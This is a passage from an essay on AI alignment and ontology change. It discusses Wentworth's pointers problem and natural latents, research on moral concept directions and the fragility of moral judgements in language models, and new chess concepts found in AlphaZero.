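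McCauley's distinction between levels reduces this worry, since a description of particles does not compete with a description of people. Parents who believe their children are made of particles still know which child has a broken leg. But the distinction doesn't help with the copied minds, where even the everyday description gives no clear answer.

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of AI alignment, describes a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so their values depend on things they infer and cannot observe directly. Some of these things may not exist. For example, an AI might try to help someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If it uses that person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the goal may refer to nothing.

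One answer is that the AI does not need to do anything, since a person can want any ghosts there are to be happy without believing in ghosts. This works for a single wish, but less well for people who justify nearly all their customs by the need to please dead ancestors. If they stop believing that the ancestors can be pleased, they might abandon the customs, keep them for other reasons, or keep only those they would have valued anyway.

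Wentworth thinks that trees are different from ghosts. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps it to predict others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make this idea precise. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. One of Alice's concepts is natural if it meets two conditions:

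- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the value of the concept, neither part tells her anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** she can work out the value from either part alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas in a closed container. Alice can find the temperature by measuring either region. Once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing about the positions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

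Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one of Alice's concepts is natural, its value can always be worked out from Bob's concepts, provided that Bob's concepts also explain everything the two parts have in common. Roughly, anything that can be learned from each part alone is something the parts have in common, so Bob's concepts must capture it. They also prove that no other concept of Alice's has this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of one part as his concept, and then Alice's concept would translate only if that part alone determined it.

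The theorem helps explain why temperature survived changes in physics, but it doesn't cover everything people value, because natural concepts do not always exist. A fracture may come close to being one, since an X-ray and the patient's attempt to walk can each reveal it. It is much harder to find two separate observations that would each settle whether a wage is fair, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about its fairness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes natural latents as only a first answer to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express.

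### Concepts learned from human writing

The optimist's third premise was that future changes in people's picture of the world will resemble past ones. AI models offer a partial test. If systems that learn very differently from people arrive at the same concepts, a new theory seems more likely to keep those concepts too. But a system can have a concept without applying it as people do in new cases. Even if it does apply the concept as people do, it may not care about what the concept refers to, just as a con artist may be an excellent judge of what will harm a victim without caring about preventing that harm.

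For everyday objects, the match between human and AI concepts is close. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million judgements by people and two AI models about which of several objects was the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects. The features that best explained the models' choices, such as whether something is an animal, closely matched those that explained people's.

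In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five moral concepts in 14 language models: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a model's "fairness direction", for example, they recorded its internal activity while it read scenarios about fairness and subtracted its average activity for other scenarios. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about fairness scored higher in that direction than posts about ordinary social norms. All five concepts passed this test in the seven models that had been trained only to predict text, and not to follow instructions, although the weakest results were only slightly better than chance.

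*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that six moral concepts had separate but related directions in smaller models. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. Some psychologists put care, fairness and liberty in one category because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another because they hold groups together. The study found no sign of these categories in the models, but six concepts were too few to rule them out.

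These results show that a system can learn value concepts from text alone. They only weakly support the optimist's premise, because the people who wrote the text already used those concepts. A European explorer could likewise have learned the concept of tapu by listening to islanders, but that would not have shown that a deeper theory would keep the concept.

Models do less well at applying the concepts to new cases. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios almost perfectly matched people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in 30 of these scenarios to alter their meaning a lot. The table gives average ratings for two of them, where negative numbers mean the act was rated as wrong.

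| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shave him" | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |

The model's response seems to have depended on the familiar wording and not on the change in meaning. Schröder and colleagues tested older models, and current ones might well account for the mosquito.

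Newer studies have found subtler differences. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judged whistleblowers. The models broadly reproduced people's judgements of character but rated the whistleblowers' motives as more helpful and less hostile than people did. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often changed whom they blamed when researchers told the same story from another person's point of view or asked for the verdict in a different format. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

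People's moral judgements also vary with how someone describes a case, so the same variation in a model's judgements does not prove that it lacks the concept. But two users of a concept can agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and a change of ontology produces many unfamiliar cases.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a better test of whether different learners arrive at the same concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers still found many human chess concepts in its internal activity.

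It also seems to have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for them in three steps:

1. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity during the plans it chose with its activity during worse plans that it had considered. A pattern that was consistently stronger in the chosen plans was a candidate concept.
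2. They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to find the right moves in new positions. This step removed nearly 98% of the candidates.
3. They dropped any that they could describe at least as well using patterns from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

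| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. With so few players, this is weak evidence that they learned particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged them to look for stranger moves, or the later puzzles may have been easier.

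The new concepts were unfamiliar but not completely alien. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king. It later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad exchange, and continues developing its other pieces. Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not this way of combining them.

AlphaZero's new chess strategies did not change what counts as winning. An optimist could hope that a deeper theory of human beings would likewise reveal new ways to harm or help people without changing what harm is. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess define checkmate exactly, and we have no such definition of harm.

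### Caring about what a concept picks out

Yu and colleagues also changed how much weight models gave to each moral concept. When they added the fairness direction to a model's internal activity, its answers to a moral questionnaire emphasized fairness more, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This worked for nearly every combination of model and concept. A system can therefore keep a concept while giving it more or less importance. Questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of how a model would act.

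Artificial agents may differ from the people who lived through past scientific revolutions, because those people had feelings that didn't depend on their theories. A chemist who gave up caloric still felt cold in winter and still wanted a fire. Someone who learns a new theory of the nervous system will still mind having a broken leg. Yudkowsky's advice to go back to the feeling behind a false theory works only if such a feeling exists. An artificial agent's goal might exist only as a function defined on its old model, and if that model turned out to be as wrong as the caloric theory, the agent would have no earlier feeling to go back to.
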